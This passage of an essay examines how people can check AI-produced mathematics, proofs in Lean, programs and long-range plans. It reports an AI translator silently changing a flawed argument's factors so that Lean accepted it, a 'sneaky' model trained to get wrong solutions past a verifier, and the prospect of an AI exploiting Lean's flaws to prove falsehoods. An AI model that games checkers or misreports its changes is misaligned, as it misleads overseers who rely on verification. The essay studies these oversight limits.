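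An independent checker, nanoda, had accepted the same proof. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists who have criticised machine verification since 1979, blame blind spots it shared with Lean. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they treat the episode as evidence that machine checking only moves the need for trust into software. But de Moura traces nanoda's failure to a separate bug that its developers had already fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have caught the error. A third checker, lean4lean, did share Lean's bug because it had copied that part of the design, so its approval would have been little evidence that the proof was correct.

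DeMillo and Lipton also point out that one false statement in a shared library would let Lean verify anything, because any claim follows from a contradiction. They are right, but this damage is easier to repair than most. Once someone finds and fixes the bug, a computer can recheck every earlier proof, and those that relied on the bug will fail.

Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, while several without one had been withdrawn. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example from the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, where a sign error invalidated three papers that had no Lean code. Aaronson still expects that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false.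 Xena advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release.

### Is it the theorem people wanted?

Mathematicians had trouble with definitions long before computers. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula that, for solids with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a solid shaped like a picture frame, the result is 0. Euler's proof concerned the solids he had in mind, and mathematicians needed another century to define them in a way that excluded the frame.

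Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, find a subtler case in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales led. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The formal theorem bounds the share filled inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r

where π/√18 is about 0.74 and c/r allows for effects at the edge. The intended statement had one constant c for all arrangements. In the formal version, c may differ from one arrangement to the next. Either version gives the 74% limit as r grows, but only the intended one gives a single error bound that works for every arrangement. The two statements differ in the order of two phrases, "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant", and no proof checker could tell which one the mathematicians wanted.

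Kallel and El Louadi argue that no software can close this gap completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a computer would need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to judge whether that version was faithful.

They also measured how much people have to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with complete Lean proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the theorem statements 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% of the total. But those statements contained 218 new definitions, often where standard ones from Lean's shared library would have worked. Checking a new definition of a technical notion takes a specialist in that field who can also read Lean. OpenAI's records listed AI agents as the reviewers.

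One of the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes, and its formal statement was 223 lines long. Within a day, someone posted a critique arguing that the groups in the construction lacked a required property. Lean had accepted a proof that they had it, and Kallel and El Louadi found that the statement defined the property in the standard way. The critique could therefore be right only if another definition was wrong or the checker had failed. Commentators found an apparent error in the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-written. But the argument was still going four weeks later, and some participants settled it for themselves by asking language models who was right.

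The shortage of readers gets worse as proofs get cheaper. OpenAI put its cost at under $2,000 a problem. At $2,000 each, a million dollars buys 500 proofs. If a field has 200 hours of expert reading time a month and each statement takes 20 hours to check, checking all 500 would take more than four years.

Specialists can check machine work well when they have time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. A committee of five physicists compared the proof's formal definitions with the standard ones and reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests,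 which the submission passed.

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, still objects to the way OpenAI presented the result. OpenAI had called it part of a million-dollar prize problem. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and earlier posts, Woit points out that the problem's official description excludes this type of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. The committee and Woit may both be right, since the theorem can describe a genuine Yang–Mills theory and still not meet the prize's requirements.

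The formal question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, turned out to differ from the one most experts cared about. The prize problem asks whether the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that they can if a carefully designed outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording from 2000 allows. But Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up by itself. Soon afterwards three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's blowup disappears without the force. The harder question stayed open until November, when Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster answered it by a different route, with heavy use of AI.

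AlphaGo's commentators also judged by the wrong goal when they counted points. Anyone can look up the goal of Go in the rules, but mathematicians found out what they had wanted from the Navier–Stokes problem partly by seeing an answer that didn't satisfy them.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

Machine proofs often come with a paper in ordinary mathematical language. Lean may not have checked the argument in the paper, though readers naturally assume it has. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct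 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is proved by a different calculation. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong, and the Navier–Stokes theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in another problem is relying on a step that Lean never checked.

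The paper may not give the reasons the proof depends on, just as a language model's comment on an engine's move may not give the real reasons for the move. But mathematicians are better placed than chess players because the actual proof is written down in full, and anyone can compare it with the paper line by line.

### What mathematicians have learned from the proofs

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists three results from November in order of how "digested" they are. All three come with Lean proofs.

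| Result | What people could read in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction | A proof written for people |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, with no outside force | A rough paper whose general strategy is clear |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | An enormous Lean proof with no paper |

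Tao can already outline the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and Buckmaster used a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had expected a proof might go this way. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson. At five seconds a line, a person working full-time would need about 12 years to read it once. Tao could say only that the proof seemed to draw on modern number theory and geometry.

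A conversation can convey more than the proof does. In September, after Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by phone, and Tao (2026) summarised them in a paragraph. The proof builds a solution in stages, adding small, rapid ripples to a slower flow. The slow flow amplifies the ripples until they take over in time for the next stage, while the ripples hardly affect the slow flow. A specialist could try this idea on another equation, so it passes the demanding test of understanding. The idea came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years.

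Mathematicians also recognised the ideas in an earlier AI result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier human work. In the terms Schut and colleagues use for AlphaZero, the proof looks like a new way of combining knowledge that people already had.

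OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be stranger, because it relies on a new kind of error-correcting code, unlike the two that specialists normally use. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper horribly written and its central construction "alien craziness" in messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She suspected there might be a more natural proof based on a third, familiar code, but she also thought people had a lot to learn from the strange one.

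Her messages date from the first evening, when almost nobody had understood any of the October proofs, so they record first reactions, like the early comments on AlphaGo's self-play games. She had already found a way to start understanding the paper by asking Astra to state clearly what one part of the construction achieves. Astra put the statement together from claims scattered through the text.

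Knowing that a proof has been verified can be useful even if nobody can read it. Among the October results, Aaronson lists the answer to a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most experts had expected the answer to be no, but it was yes. Researchers who would have spent years trying to prove the opposite can stop, whether or not they ever follow the argument. DeMillo and Lipton think a proof that nobody can read is nearly useless, because it conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified. They are right that mathematicians value proofs largely for helping them solve the next problem, and that one bit doesn't help them do so.

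In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them himself. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's mathematical library, defends formal proof on the grounds that formalising mathematics helps people understand it better. That is plausible for people who write the Lean code, because they have to make every vague step precise. But people don't gain that understanding from 17.4 million lines written by a machine unless they rebuild the argument for themselves, which Aaronson expects to take years.

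### Programs and the cases nobody tried

Most programs have not been proved correct, and people check them mainly by running tests. Suppose a payment program fails on one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests all pass is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the program then handles five million payments a day, it will get about five of them wrong. An attacker who discovers the bad input can use it as often as they like, as Kellin Pelrine could beat a Go bot with rings again and again.

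The bug in Lean's kernel is a real example. People who wrote proofs in the normal way didn't run into it, because another part of Lean caught the faulty input first. The false Collatz proof got through because its definitions went straight to the kernel. Ordinary use had shown very little about what would happen when a person or an AI system looked for a weakness.

Programmers can prove that a program is correct, but they then face the same problem with definitions as mathematicians. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The requirement also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. Kallel and El Louadi also draw on the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program can't guarantee how a physical computer will behave.

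A programmer at least learns something definite from a failed test, and anyone can rerun it. Programmers can fix many errors with an update, but an update won't recover stolen data or reverse a medical overdose. Whether it is safe to rely on tests therefore depends on what the program controls.

### Plans whose results come late

People may have no test to run on a long-range plan. For example, a machine might advise a city to close a reservoir and rely on groundwater, a plan that could fail in a severe drought. If such droughts happen on average once in 20 years, the chance of getting through the first five years without one is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. By the time the city discovers the problem, it may have sold the reservoir land. If the water runs short, nobody can replay those years with the reservoir open to see whether the plan was to blame.

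The city could ask for predictions it can check sooner, such as the groundwater level each spring, much as Matthew Sadler forecast the course of one of Leela's games. A wrong prediction would give the city an early warning. Correct predictions would be weaker evidence, because normal years don't test what happens in a drought.

The reason for a plan matters more here than the reason for a chess move. If the machine's advice depends on a river refilling the groundwater, the city has to know this so that it can reconsider the plan when a farm upstream starts taking the water. People who have only the instruction can't tell when it no longer applies. The operators of Michie's steel mill had this problem even though they could see the results of the computer's decisions.

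### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of explaining finished work, developers can train a machine to produce work that is easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They repeated three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained a larger "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
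3. They trained a "sneaky" model to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would also accept, and used these to improve the verifier in the next round.

Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to check. With the new method, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's solutions as its training went on. However, the helpful model's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer.

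Whether clearer answers are worth the loss in accuracy depends on how much harm an undetected error does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained only for correctness gets 80 of 100 answers right, and one trained for clarity gets 65. A person checking the answers never rejects a right one, and catches half of the first model's errors and 90% of the second's. That leaves 10 undetected errors from the first model and three or four from the second. A student doing homework might prefer the first model, and an engineer checking a bridge would probably want the second. The school problems Kirchner and colleagues used are far simpler than either job.

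However, people in their experiment became worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes as that model improved. Clear writing helps a person check an honest solution, but a model trained to mislead can also learn to write convincingly. Formal proof avoids this problem because an argument's persuasiveness doesn't affect the kernel's check.

### Are games the wrong comparison?

In some respects, games are harder to check than other machine work. A mathematical proof is usually far easier to check than to find, and a computer can check even one that runs to 17.4 million lines. A chess move rarely comes with a proof that can be checked. To prove that a quiet move wins, someone would have to show a winning answer to every possible defence, which is far too much to write down except in small endings. People's struggles with engine moves may therefore make the prospects for checking proofs, and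 some programs, look worse than they are.

Chess engines also can't answer questions, while a language model can restate its argument, as Astra did for Moshkovitz, or try again when someone says a step is unclear. A developer can ask for a program in small, well-labelled parts, but nobody designs a top engine to play moves that people can check. So even if grandmasters can't explain an engine's quiet rook move, that is poor evidence about whether people can check work designed for readers.

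In other respects the comparison is too reassuring. Engines don't try to persuade anyone, so we can't learn much from commentators' misjudgments of them about how people would cope with a machine that tried to persuade them. Go professionals learned from many thousands of corrected moves, but a city can't try out thousands of water plans. Mistakes also have different consequences in the four kinds of work.

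| | Is there a final verdict? | Is it cheap? | Can a harmful error be undone? | Does safety require knowing the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Yes, on who won. On a single move, only where a tablebase exists. | Yes | There is rarely any harm, and the players can start again. | No |
| Proofs | Yes, on whether the proof is valid. No, on whether the theorem is the one people wanted. | The computer's check is cheap. Expert reading of the definitions is not. | Usually. Authors can withdraw a result, though later work may depend on it. | Not to rely on the theorem, if experts have checked what it says. |
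| Programs | Only for the cases tried, or for a written requirement that someone has proved. | Tests are cheap. Finding the dangerous untested case may not be. | Sometimes. An update fixes the program but not the damage already done. | Often, when conditions change or someone attacks the program. |
| Plans | Only once the results arrive, and even then the cause may be unclear. | No | Often not | Usually, because people have to notice when the plan no longer applies. |
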